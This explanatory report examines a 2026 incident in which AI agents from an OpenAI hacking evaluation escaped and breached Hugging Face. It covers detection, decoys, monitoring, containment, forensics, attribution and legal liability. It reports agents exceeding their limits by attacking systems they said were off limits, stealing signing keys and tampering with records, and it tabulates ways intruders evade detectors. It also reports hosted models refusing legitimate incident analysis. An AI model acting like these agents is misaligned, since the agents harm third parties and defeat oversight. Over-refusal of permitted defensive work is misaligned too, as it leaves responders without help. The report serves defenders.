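Elastic recommends building rules around the outcomes an intruder has to achieve, whatever tools they use. The four main outcomes are a worker starting a shell or a download program, a process collecting credentials, somebody using those credentials in an unusual way, and a new or AI-related program contacting an unusual address. Elastic advises applying these rules even to approved agents and dataset workers. At Hugging Face, a trusted worker carried out the agents' commands, so a rule that exempted trusted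 programs would have missed them.

Elastic, which sells detection software, replayed the intrusion through its own product to show how alerts combine into a single account of the attack. The replay used mock data based on public reports, so it shows that the product can piece together an attack its makers already understand. It is much weaker evidence that the product would have recognised this attack on a live system. Elastic says it doesn't claim complete coverage, particularly against agents designed to evade its rules.

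Kaspersky favours a location-based rule that raises an alert when somebody uses an internal machine's credentials from outside the network, as the agents did. It describes such rules as simple to write and rarely wrong. They are less useful once an intruder has joined the private network.

Kaspersky also says that a single key registered 181 devices on the private network without triggering an alert. Delinea counted 181 enrolments too, but noze says these were already enrolled devices that the agents could reach. If noze is right, the number isn't evidence that alerts were missed. An alert on repeated use of one enrolment key still seems worthwhile, provided it allows for build systems that register many short-lived machines.

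### Signs that the intruder is an agent

Other signals suggest that an intruder is an AI agent. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists parallel activity, invented text in the logs, repeated actions and routes that no human would choose. Nearly 700 heads of corporate security contributed to the post-mortem, according to iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*.

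The agents often repeated steps that had already succeeded, probably because parallel copies had lost track of one another. They followed skilled moves with malformed or pointless commands, and left encryption keys behind. Their searches contained the names of benchmarks, which revealed their target. Wolf found this target odd, remarking that "this guy is just looking at cybersecurity data sets", whereas a human attacker would want something to sell.

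These signs were useful in July, but they are a poor basis for alerts because many of a hosting platform's customers use agents for legitimate work, and those agents also repeat themselves and garble commands. Searching for a benchmark is normal on a site that hosts benchmarks, though it would be strange coming from a production worker.

| Signal | Innocent explanation | How an intruder could avoid it |
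| --- | --- | --- |
| Worker starts a shell | A file converter that needs one | Run code inside the worker's own process |
| One identity reads many secrets | Deployment or backup software | Read only a few, slowly |
| Credential used from a new place | A replacement machine | Work only from the machine that owns it |
| Successful steps repeated | Automatic retries | Coordinate the agents better |
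| Skilled move, then a malformed one | A customer's own agent | Check commands before sending them |
| Benchmark names in searches | A researcher looking for data | Leave the names out |

To avoid the first three signals, an intruder has to give up something, usually speed or reach. A better model or better software around it is mostly enough to avoid the others. The post-mortem also warns that its observations may not hold for later attacks. Elastic reaches a similar conclusion and recommends using signs of an agent as context for other alerts, not as grounds for blocking.

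They can still help after an alert, because responders who know they face an agent can expect it to retry within minutes and to work in several places at once. The post-mortem suggests discarding garbled commands as routine noise and paying more attention to invented text or fragments of a model's reasoning. A single malformed command may mean nothing, but a platform that discards individual errors should still count them. Kaspersky notes that legitimate work rarely causes hundreds of login failures in ten minutes across four systems.

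### Decoy credentials and other traps

A decoy is a credential, account or machine with no real purpose, so any use of it is suspicious. This largely removes the base-rate problem. Rob Lee, who co-wrote the post-mortem, argues on the website of SANS, a security training organisation, that companies should deploy decoys liberally, including fake identities, credentials, package registries and whole clusters. He says that each of the July agents' probes looked too minor to escalate, and that agents can't easily tell a real credential or system from a fake one.

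Lee offers this as advice and reports no trial of decoys against agents. The evidence from incidents is encouraging but indirect. In July, an agent confirmed that the 14 exposed tokens had write access before sharing them, and agents tested a token for Hugging Face's internal messaging through several relays. A decoy among those credentials would have raised an alert at the first test. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude claimed to have credentials that didn't work, which suggests it wasn't examining what it found very critically.

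The 2026 incidents at Anthropic and AISI also support Lee's point that models struggle to tell real systems from fake ones, although they involved the opposite mistake. Claude Mythos 5 described real systems as simulated and attacked them anyway. A model that behaves like this could suspect that a system is a decoy and still trigger it.

Decoys work better against an intruder that tries everything. If Hugging Face had added four decoys to the Secret that held 136 keys, and an intruder that couldn't tell them apart had tried some of the 140 at random, each additional key it tried would have made it more likely to hit a decoy.

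| Keys tried | Chance of using at least one decoy |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 83% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

An agent that tested most of the keys would almost certainly be noticed, but a careful person who tried only the ten most useful-looking ones probably would not. Both would use the keys' names to decide which to try, so a decoy needs a tempting name. The agents wanted material about ExploitGym and CyberGym, so a private dataset that seemed to contain it might have attracted them before they reached anything real.

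Decoy credentials work better inside a platform than in public. Secret scanners and researchers test the tokens they find in public files, as Truffle Security did, so a public decoy would cause repeated false alarms. The platform also has to configure its own scanners to recognize the decoys.

Agents that share information can also warn each other about traps. On the July message board, one agent that recognised a trap could have alerted hundreds of others. OpenAI plans to add "deception-based tripwires" to its research environment. If models encounter these traps during training, they may also learn to avoid them without learning to stay within bounds.

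### OpenAI's missed signals

An operator has a large advantage over the platform its agents attack because it knows which agents are running, can read their reasoning, and can stop them all. OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before the July intrusion.

Around 26 May, one of OpenAI's internal teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. OpenAI doesn't say what the team did about it.

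On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported a port sweep in the research network. In a port sweep, a program tries many connection points to find out which services respond. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and worked out that its agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route through the network. Their explanation was essentially correct, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.

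OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. Port sweeps are normal in a hacking test, and an alert with a known cause is easy to treat as settled, but this sweep was in OpenAI's own network, outside the exercise. Agents had taken administrator rights over Artifactory the previous evening but did not run their first plugin there until 29 June. Halting them on 27 June would have stopped them before they could execute commands on Artifactory.

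The 5 July alert followed the outage the agents had caused. This time, responders found an unauthorised user, unauthorised repositories and plugins that could run commands. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the store. But it resumed its tests two days later, and agents were soon back on the internet.

OpenAI had treated the event as a flaw in Artifactory and responded quickly to it, but had not addressed its agents' looking for flaws and telling one another about them. According to the company, leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time that the message board existed or how much the communication mattered. Responders had identified the board eight days earlier, but the information hadn't reached the people who could act on it.

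At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, the monitoring tool flagged unusual use of Artifactory's cloud identities. The alert led responders to end the ExploitGym runs, but they didn't begin stopping them until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets and became administrators of a cluster.

OpenAI's staff investigated all three alerts, even though each came on a weekend and the one on 5 July fell during the American Independence Day holiday. Weekend staffing therefore doesn't explain the failure at OpenAI, though it may explain the one at Hugging Face. After the first two alerts, OpenAI's responders or their managers judged that the tests could go on.

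### Monitoring what the models write

OpenAI now relies more on monitoring chains of thought. An AI monitor checks an agent's reasoning and actions for signs of deception, cheating, data theft or attempts to get around security. Before July, the company used such monitors mainly on staff members' coding agents, not on research runs like ExploitGym. OpenAI says its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

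Someone would probably have been paged, because the agents wrote plainly about what they were doing, and some stated that Hugging Face was off limits. OpenAI says its models were also explicit about their attempts to deceive graders, and none of the tampering it observed altered the logs that monitors read.

Having more agents also makes detection more likely. More than 50 had posted on the main board within a few hours of its creation. If a monitor had only a 10% chance of flagging each of them, independently, it would have about a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of flagging at least one. That chance would be lower if the monitor had a blind spot common to all the transcripts.

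OpenAI's claim about timing is also modest, because the monitor could have missed two days of activity and still met it. Agents reached the internet more than three days before a Hugging Face worker first returned its secrets. A page one day before that leak would have come early on 10 July, about five hours before an agent shared the 14 tokens.

But OpenAI made this claim with hindsight. It acknowledges that knowing about the incident helped it improve its searches for this kind of behaviour, and any monitor will look good on a case its makers have studied. The independent review didn't test the claim. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI's investigation process and planned fixes were out of scope.

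OpenAI also gives no rate of false alarms. This rate matters a lot because ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so thousands of agents that follow the rules also write about exploits and stolen flags. With 30,000 runs and a false-alarm rate of 1%, staff would get 300 false alerts. The company's other retrospective results have a similar gap. It says its production filters would have flagged ExploitGym work as unsafe, but those filters are meant to flag hacking and would presumably have flagged the permitted attacks too.

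In "auto-review", a second model checks any action that needs extra permissions before the agent can take it. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. OpenAI doesn't say how many runs it tested or how often auto-review flagged harmless actions. Unlike paging someone, auto-review can block an action without waiting for a person to respond.

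A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning also must not treat that reasoning as reliable. If a monitor had accepted Mythos 5's statements about simulation, it would have classified the activity as a harmless exercise. Checking the stated reasons against network logs would help, since the logs would show connections to real companies.

Even a perfect monitor would not have been enough under OpenAI's earlier practice. On 27 June, its staff received an alert and diagnosed it correctly, but the run continued. The more important change may be that OpenAI now expects teams that receive a page to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The staff on duty on 27 June could not have shown this, because the alert was genuine.

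The rule would also have helped on 19 July. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor's finding. If staff had then taken another 30 minutes to decide, the pause would have come by about 13:03, an hour and forty minutes before agents stole the tokens for the build platform.

If false alarms are common, a strict rule will repeatedly interrupt valuable research for nothing, and staff will be tempted to interpret "conclusively" loosely. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers a page. Operators can check whether such arrangements work by planting a misbehaving agent in a test without warning the staff on duty, preferably on a weekend, and measuring how long it takes for every agent in the run to stop.

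## Cutting off the agents and reconstructing what they did

After Hugging Face's staff responded to the alert, they had to remove the agents from several clusters and find out what the agents had read. OpenAI had a similar job a week later, though it could also switch the agents off. By then, other agents had already got back in using something that earlier agents had left behind.

### Getting the agents out of Hugging Face

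According to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's July timeline, the security team traced the intrusion to the software that fills in dataset configurations. The team shut that software down and cut internal network access.

Blocking individual outbound routes was not enough. ZenML reports that the agents switched to another route whenever one closed, and that their message format worked over several kinds of public service. It is safer to block all outbound connections from the affected systems and then restore the few they need, even though features such as dataset previews stop working in the meantime.

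The team also worked with the provider to shut down the agents' base on the Modal customer's machine. The later reconstruction depends on logs from that machine, according to the summary Schneier quotes, so wiping the machine first would have destroyed some of the best evidence.

The next step is to fix the flaw that let the agents in. Hugging Face did this by removing template evaluation from the software that reads dataset configurations. A platform has to fix the flaw before it cleans up its workers, because it constantly starts new ones and the agents could break into those the same way.

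Responders then rotate stolen credentials, which means issuing new ones and disabling the old ones. Hugging Face replaced its network keys, cloud keys, database credentials and token-signing keys, including those for clusters that the agents had not entered. Staff can disable a stolen key immediately, but if they put the new key on a machine that the intruder still controls, the intruder gets that one too. Any service that needs the key therefore has to stop until its machine is clean.

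In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face said that it had rebuilt the compromised nodes. ZenML reports that it also rebuilt its compromised core clusters from scratch as an extra precaution. The agents had installed programs on eleven machines that restarted if someone removed them. Suppose staff had cleaned those machines by hand, with a 95% chance of removing everything from each one. If the chances are independent, the chance of getting all eleven clean is

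0.95¹¹ ≈ 57%.

Rebuilding the clusters removes the agent's programs, including any that investigators missed. But the new clusters start from stored container images, so the platform has to check those images first, because an altered one would reintroduce the agent's code. The platform also needs stricter admission rules before the new clusters start work. Otherwise, an agent that still has a credential the platform failed to revoke could create another privileged pod.

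Checks of published software should start early because other companies keep downloading the packages, though lists like this one often put them last. Hugging Face had finished its first check by 16 July. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, calls such results "bounded findings" because the absence of unauthorised packages doesn't mean that nobody had write access. In this case, the agents did have write access. Matching digests also don't rule out tampering, because a package released from altered source code would still match. Hugging Face's separate review of code changes covers that possibility.

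### What OpenAI shut down

OpenAI's responders started ending the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC on 19 July. In the first hours of 20 July, they terminated six pods and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

Deleting the accounts before stopping the agents would have achieved little, because agents that were still running could have replaced the accounts about as fast as staff deleted them. On 26 June, agents created their first administrator account 13 minutes after obtaining an administrator token, and a second one nine minutes later. Even with the runs ending, an account that an agent had created at 16:48 on 19 July survived until 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after the shutdown began.

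OpenAI also preserved the files that agents had stored in the Organization 1 account before removing them from public view. Its staff found Hugging Face's credentials among the preserved files. If responders had emptied the account without keeping copies, OpenAI might have taken longer to connect its own incident with Hugging Face's.

The company then reinstalled the machines it knew were compromised and started a full rebuild of the affected cluster, the managed Kubernetes environment, a database and the storage systems. Its report doesn't mention replacing the 956 secrets that agents had read that afternoon. A full rebuild would normally involve new credentials, but some of those secrets may have given access to systems that weren't rebuilt.

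Somebody could still start new runs after the current ones were stopped, as OpenAI had done on 7 July after its previous clean-up. This time OpenAI blocked ExploitGym entirely and removed it from its list of evaluations. Lower-risk cyber tests did not automatically get permission to restart.

Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July, staff reported that they had stopped all work involving the internal research model's family and locked down the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped training and running the model and its derivatives. Four days later, it found and shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) that had been handling a small amount of traffic.

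OpenAI reports no attack by that checkpoint, but finding the last running version inside the company took ten days from the alert. A large laboratory may save many checkpoints of each model, and researchers copy them for their own experiments. To shut down a model completely, the laboratory needs an up-to-date record of where its copies are. OpenAI has since moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, deleted the available copies from their original locations and begun changing the keys that protect them.

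### The key that earlier agents left behind

Agents regained administrator rights over OpenAI's package store on 19 July using a key that other agents had stolen six days earlier.

At 08:46 UTC on 13 July, agents running code on Artifactory took its key for signing access tokens and used the key to forge an administrator token. They left an encrypted copy of the key in the readable cache, along with the material needed to decrypt it and their code for forging tokens.

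In a separate run, the later agents decrypted the key and made a new administrator token. Their model came from the same family as the later Astra models but had different post-training, the stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour. OpenAI points out that because the agents had the key, they did not need a hidden program in Artifactory to get back in.

OpenAI had not noticed the theft on 13 July, so it had no reason to clean up after it. Even a company that had noticed could easily have chosen the wrong cleanup steps.

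| Step after 13 July | Effect on the takeover of 19 July |
| --- | --- |
| Ending the runs of the agents that stole the key | None, because a later run used the files |
| Deleting accounts that agents had created | None, because the forged token was new |
| Patching the flaw the agents had used | None, because they no longer needed it |
| Erasing the readable cache | Removes the files these agents found, but not copies elsewhere |
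| Replacing the signing key | Makes the stolen key useless |

Erasing the cache would have left at least one risk, because OpenAI's investigation found that an earlier run had also sent an Artifactory signing key to an outside site. Replacing the key makes every copy of the old one useless, but agents could steal the new key in the same way unless somebody has also patched the flaw.

What ordinary intruders leave behind is mostly useful to the same people. At OpenAI, the next agents had similar tasks, could search the same storage and could understand what they found. Operators therefore have to treat any storage that a misbehaving agent could write to as though it contained instructions for the next agent, even if they switch to another model.

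### What a platform can't stop

Hugging Face could close its own systems, but the agents were still running on OpenAI's machines, so it had to assume they might come back through another flaw. Blocking the machines they had used would not have helped much. According to ZenML, each of the agents' temporary sandboxes started with a new identity and a random name, and the agents downloaded their tools again and carried on.

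A platform can ask other companies for help, as Hugging Face did with the provider of the outside base. Each request covers only one relay or account, and the other company has to agree that something is wrong.

OpenAI could end all the runs and block access to the model, but only Hugging Face could disable the stolen credentials that OpenAI's staff found on 20 July. Until then, OpenAI did not know whom the agents had attacked, and Hugging Face, which knew about the attack, did not know whom to ask to stop it.

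OpenAI is building tools that can halt evaluations across the company by type of work, type of agent or task. They would have helped on 19 July, when responders had to trace the alert to ExploitGym and then find the active runs. They don't help a platform when the operator is hostile or is running an open-weight model on its own hardware, so in those cases the platform has to rely on its own containment.

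### Reading 17,000 actions

To contain the intrusion fully, Hugging Face needed to know which credentials the agents had taken and what they had done with them. The engineers had 17,613 recovered actions. At one minute each, reading them all would take one person about 294 hours, or 37 eight-hour days. The engineers grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters, which would still take roughly 13 days at that pace, and many actions contained encrypted text that would take longer than a minute to read.

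Hugging Face therefore ran AI analysis agents over the whole log. The agents rebuilt the timeline, collected the addresses and other traces that reveal an intruder, listed the credentials involved, and tried to separate real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

The agents had split much of their data into pieces, scrambled it with a key and compressed it. noze reports that the engineers found four times as many secrets after recovering the key as they had with a plain search of the logs. The key had leaked into the logs, according to ZenML.

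In this case, a company that replaced only the credentials visible in its logs would have missed three in four. It is safer to replace every credential that a compromised machine could reach, without waiting for the analysis. The decoded data can then help answer other questions, such as which customers' files the agents copied.

Some results of this kind of analysis are easier to trust than others. If a model recovers the right key, the scrambled data becomes readable, so anyone can check the result. Deciding whether an action was a decoy takes judgement, and a model can quickly misjudge thousands of actions. Investigators also need to check the agents' own records against the platform's logs, because some agents tried to tamper with their records (Greenblatt, 2026).

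The reconstruction is also incomplete. The engineers deciphered most of the payloads and recovered 17,613 actions, but the true total is probably higher. In July, noze noted that no outside forensic team had yet confirmed the findings. OpenAI's later report supports much of the account from the agents' side, though the two companies still disagree on details such as how the agents used their forged tokens.

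### The models that refused

Hugging Face first tried to do this analysis with hosted models, which run on a provider's machines and are available through an API. It had to send them large quantities of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face did not name the models in its disclosure, but noze and ZenML both identify them, from the later timeline, as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable.

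The engineers switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They ran it on Hugging Face's own machines in a quantised version, which stores the model's parameters less precisely to save memory. GLM-5.2 deciphered most of the payloads and helped build a tool for browsing the agents' actions.

Hugging Face's security team cut off the agents, and the company's disclosure describes GLM-5.2 as doing the forensic analysis. Some press coverage gave the model too much credit. The page title of *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026), for example, says that GLM-5.2 "stops" OpenAI's rogue model. The story attracted attention partly because the United States was then considering restrictions on open-weight models. A ban that covered models like GLM-5.2 would have removed Hugging Face's fallback.

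Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs has had the same trouble. He said in SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* that he still uses the older Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis. He argues that a response to attacks at machine speed "can't run on models that refuse to examine the evidence".

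Hugging Face calls the problem an asymmetry because usage rules restricted its own work but not the attacker's, whether the attacker was using an open-weight model or had bypassed a hosted model's safeguards. Hugging Face did not yet know that OpenAI itself had switched off the filters. It added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was sharing its experience with the providers.

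Providers can't easily tell responders from attackers, because a responder who asks a model to decode an attack program and an attacker who asks for help with a stolen one can send identical text. Attackers have already used false cover stories to get Claude's help, so a filter that let through everyone who claimed to be investigating an incident would soon let attackers through too. Anthropic had also come under political pressure. SC Media reports that the US government temporarily restricted access to both Claude Mythos and Fable because of Mythos's hacking ability, and that Fable came with strict safeguards meant to refuse cybersecurity tasks.

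How much a refusal protects anyone depends on the task. GLM-5.2 was good enough to decode the July payloads, and attackers can download it as easily as Hugging Face can, so blocking that work on hosted models does little to hinder attackers and slows responders during an emergency. Blocking is much easier to justify when the task is finding new flaws in a well-defended network, where the best hosted models can do things that weaker ones can't. A provider could reasonably be more lenient about explaining an old attack than about writing a new one, but the current filters seem to treat both kinds of request the same way. The distinction isn't always clear, because decoding an attack program can produce a working copy of it.

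### Access for verified defenders

The providers mainly respond by looking at who is asking as well as what they ask. SC Media describes two programmes that reserve the most capable cyber models for approved users: Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and Trusted Access for Cyber, part of OpenAI's Daybreak programme.

By November, OpenAI was describing Daybreak as a programme for "trusted defenders" doing authorised security work. That work includes reviewing software, testing fixes and investigating suspicious activity, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. Investigating suspicious activity is close to what Hugging Face needed in July.

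Cost can also limit defenders' access to AI tools. *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI offered $1 billion in AI credits to defenders who could not afford Daybreak. On 5 November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and patching flaws. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the model has stricter safeguards against misuse and that OpenAI trained it to be more cautious about what a user intends. That caution could help or hinder a responder, whose request may consist almost entirely of someone else's attack code.

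OpenAI argues for moving quickly on the grounds that defenders have only a limited time to benefit. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, calls this time a "defender's window", which will close when strong offensive abilities become widely available. The argument is plausible, given how soon open-weight models have followed hosted ones. But it also suits OpenAI's commercial interests, since the company sells the models, and it holds only if the defenders who need access get it.

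Verified access fits planned work better than emergencies. A government agency or a large bank can apply months ahead, but a small company may first look for such a programme during an intrusion, when it has no time for an identity check. The provider still has to watch what approved accounts do, because an attacker who stole a verified defender's login would get a model with fewer restrictions.

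Even with instant approval, using a hosted model would have meant giving another company the live credentials that filled Hugging Face's logs. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so the attack data and the credentials stayed there. If it had been able to use OpenAI's models that week, it would have unknowingly sent the evidence to the company whose agents had carried out the attack.

### Having a model ready

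Hugging Face advises other defenders to check a capable model and have it running on their own infrastructure before an incident. noze adds that the incident plan should name the model to use when the usual one refuses, and that staff should test it in advance.

For a realistic test, staff could give both models the logs of an old incident they already understand, and check whether their usual hosted model refuses and what the local one misses. The analysis system needs its own isolated machines because the model will handle live attack programs and read text that an intruder wrote.

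AI companies can get the hardware more easily than most other companies can. One commenter on Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether a victim with few graphics processors could do the same. Another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four "sparks", apparently Nvidia's small desktop AI computers. A company that can't afford those could share a system with others in its industry or pay a forensic firm that already has one, though the credentials would then leave its own machines.

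It also makes sense to download the model early and record its digest. Many companies would get it from Hugging Face, the platform under attack in July. Its public models turned out to be untouched, but nobody outside Hugging Face could have known that while the agents still had access.

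## Attribution, notification and legal responsibility

By 16 July, Hugging Face had shut the agents out and established much of what they had done, but it did not know who was running them. It learned that four days later, when it compared evidence with OpenAI.

### Why Hugging Face could not identify the operator

Investigators usually trace an intruder through network addresses, accounts and tools. In July, the addresses led to a Modal customer's machine and to public relay services, and the accounts belonged to real Hugging Face users who had exposed their tokens. The agents wrote many of their scripts during the attack, and investigators can't tell from a command which model wrote it.

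According to the podcast SuperDataScience, Hugging Face could say only that the attacker looked like an autonomous agent system built on a security-research harness and running an unknown model. This was a good guess, but many companies, universities and criminals could have had such a harness. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

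Hugging Face's investigators did find one clue that pointed to OpenAI, the host name of its Artifactory server. OpenAI doesn't say when the investigators found it or whether the name identified the company, and the name of an internal server often means nothing to an outsider.

### How the two companies made the link

On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials its staff had found in the agents' storage account at Organization 1. OpenAI's findings matched Hugging Face's own. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its response, and its investigators had seen the same storage account and had the Artifactory host name.

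The credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because the agents had left live credentials in public repositories where anyone could have copied them. An unrelated intruder is much less likely to have also used the same storage account and left traces of OpenAI's internal server.

California has since sued OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's report, however, describes an internal alert on 19 July and says that OpenAI itself asked for help. But the alert concerned OpenAI's own network, and OpenAI needed Hugging Face's reply to connect the alert with the attack.

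OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July. If Hugging Face had found the storage account and host name by then and sent them to the large AI laboratories, OpenAI could have searched its records three days earlier and might have stopped its tests before agents took over one of its clusters on 19 July. A victim has reason to withhold such details because one of the recipients may be the attacker. It could still share a few identifiers that are useless for an attack, such as account names, and keep the rest of its evidence private.

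### Who found out, and when

| Date (2026) | Who disclosed it | What they disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, to the public | An autonomous agent had broken in |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face, to each other | Their two incidents were connected |
| 21 July | OpenAI, to the public | Its models were responsible |
| 28 July | OpenAI, to the public | Agents had also used four accounts on four services |
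| 26 August | OpenAI, to the public | The full technical report |
| 21 September | Parse's founders and collaborators, to Hugging Face | A list of links holding the agents' scripts |
| 24 September | The same group, to OpenAI | The same list |

On 28 July, OpenAI promised to notify the owners of the four services directly (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Other companies waited longer. Parse's founders did not learn until 11 September that agents had tried to use their product in June. They then found shortened links that had exposed Hugging Face keys and other sensitive data for more than two months. Hugging Face had revoked the keys in July, so the remaining risk came mainly from details of its internal systems, which it asked the group to redact.

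OpenAI has since warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. California alleges that some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

Targets often don't notice an agent's activity. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) points out that two of the three organisations covered by Anthropic's first disclosure had not detected its models' activity. Anthropic had not noticed it either until OpenAI's announcement prompted it to review its old transcripts. An operator that keeps complete records and reviews them can therefore warn victims who might otherwise never find out.

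Early accounts can also implicate the wrong people. Dubach records that Hugging Face corrected its description of the outside parties on 30 July. The maintainers of ExploitGym had no part in running OpenAI's test, and an unknown third party had set up the application on Modal that used the CyberGym name.

### Making agents identify themselves

Several proposals would let a website identify who operates an agent. In one, the operator publishes a public key on its own site and uses the matching secret key to sign its agents' web requests. Each signature covers the request's destination and time. The receiving site fetches the public key and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that somebody with the operator's secret key made the request recently, but it doesn't show that the request is harmless.

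An agent identifier adds a number for the particular run. The operator can look up that number in its records, so a site that notices a problem can report the run without describing the traffic. The operator also has to publish an abuse contact and have somebody on duty who can stop the run. Without that person, the site would know who was responsible but could not get the agent stopped.

These measures would help most with agents that stay within their operator's systems. Amazon complained in a lawsuit that a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity had entered customers' accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Perplexity could have solved that by signing the agent's requests. Microlink would also have known whom to ask about its unusual traffic in June if those requests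 had been signed.

Signatures are less reliable for identifying an agent that has left its sandbox. If the operator's gateway adds the signature, requests that bypass the gateway don't carry one. In July, most of the agents' requests to Hugging Face came from a relay or a hijacked machine, so any signature on them would have identified the wrong party. If the agent holds the key, it can leave its requests unsigned, or another agent can steal the key, as agents did with several signing keys that month. A criminal running an open-weight model has no reason to sign requests. Platforms can't refuse every unsigned request, because people's browsers don't sign theirs.

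Signing might still have exposed the July escape near its start. On 8 July, agents were using Artifactory to request material from Hugging Face. If OpenAI had signed all traffic leaving its network, at a point beyond Artifactory that the agents did not control, those requests would have identified OpenAI as their source. Hugging Face could then have contacted OpenAI three days before the agents took secrets from the first worker.

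Willison found that Hugging Face's security.txt, a standard file for reporting security flaws, now includes a note to AI agents. The note points them to the public copy of CyberGym and says there is "no need to hack us". This might deter an agent that is only looking for the benchmark. But the July agents had already read ExploitGym's public code, and Swarm traces reports that they ignored a warning from Hugging Face that the data they were taking was sensitive.

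### Intent under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Once investigators identify the operator, they can ask whether it broke the law. The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks a person who did what the agents did would probably have violated it. But the law's main offences require intent, and nobody at OpenAI chose to access Hugging Face's systems.

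Cohen and her colleagues at the law firm Ballard Spahr think prosecutors could get around this by using a clause that covers anyone who "recklessly causes damage". OpenAI gave highly capable models a hacking task, switched off their safeguards and left them a partial route to the internet. A prosecutor could argue that in doing so it disregarded a known risk.

However, the same clause applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization, so recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the access. The paper also cites a case in which a court let a claim proceed against Porsche over a remote software update that had unintended effects on a car. But Porsche intended to access the car, whereas OpenAI did not intend to access Hugging Face.

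Schneier asks how OpenAI's case differs from that of the 1988 Morris worm, which he describes as "also an experiment that escaped the lab". Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and disabled many of them. He said he had not intended to disable them, but a court upheld his conviction in 1991.

Morris designed his program to enter other people's machines, whereas OpenAI designed a test in which agents were supposed to attack only assigned targets. The court in Morris's case held that the government had to prove he intended the access, but not that he intended the damage. Under that ruling, OpenAI could not defend itself by arguing that it meant no harm, but it could still use the more important defence that it did not intend the access. A reader who replied to Schneier similarly argued that the July case looks more like recklessness,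 which the law may not cover.

A prosecutor might close that gap by arguing that OpenAI knew what would happen. An internal team had seen agents reach the internet in May, and staff had traced a port sweep to ExploitGym on 27 June. Ryan Calo, a law professor and co-director of the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, thinks a criminal case would be unlikely to succeed. He says a company would have to be at least reckless, which he describes as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. That is stricter than the usual meaning of recklessness, which is ignoring a serious risk. The warnings show that OpenAI had reason to expect another escape, but not that it was nearly certain of a break-in at another company. Calo adds that foreseeability should be easier to prove in future cases, now that such incidents have begun to happen.

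A bolder argument would attribute the agents' knowledge to their operator. Some agents wrote that they had no permission to attack Hugging Face and attacked it anyway. Courts can hold a company responsible for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work, and could in theory treat an agent's knowledge similarly. Cohen and colleagues note that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. Accepting this argument would make operators criminally responsible for deliberate acts by their agents that no person had foreseen, and most judges would probably want a legislature to make that decision.

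### Who "accesses" a computer

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, issued one of the first major rulings on agents under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In Amazon's case against Perplexity, it lifted an order that had kept Perplexity's agent off Amazon's site. As Cooley explains, the court held that the person using a software tool, not the tool itself, accesses a computer. The customer had asked the agent to shop, so the customer had accessed Amazon.

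The facts favoured Perplexity because only the customer's computer communicated with Amazon. The agent sent screenshots from that computer to Perplexity's servers, which returned instructions. The court did not decide whether a maker could be liable if its agent were more autonomous or if the maker contacted the website directly. It considered only whether Amazon was likely to win, and it did not rule on contract or other claims.

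No customer was directing OpenAI's agents in July. OpenAI made the models, chose the tasks and ran the machines, so if any person or company accessed Hugging Face through those agents, OpenAI is the obvious candidate. This weakens any defense OpenAI could base on the idea that access requires a person. The ruling doesn't settle whether the access was intentional.

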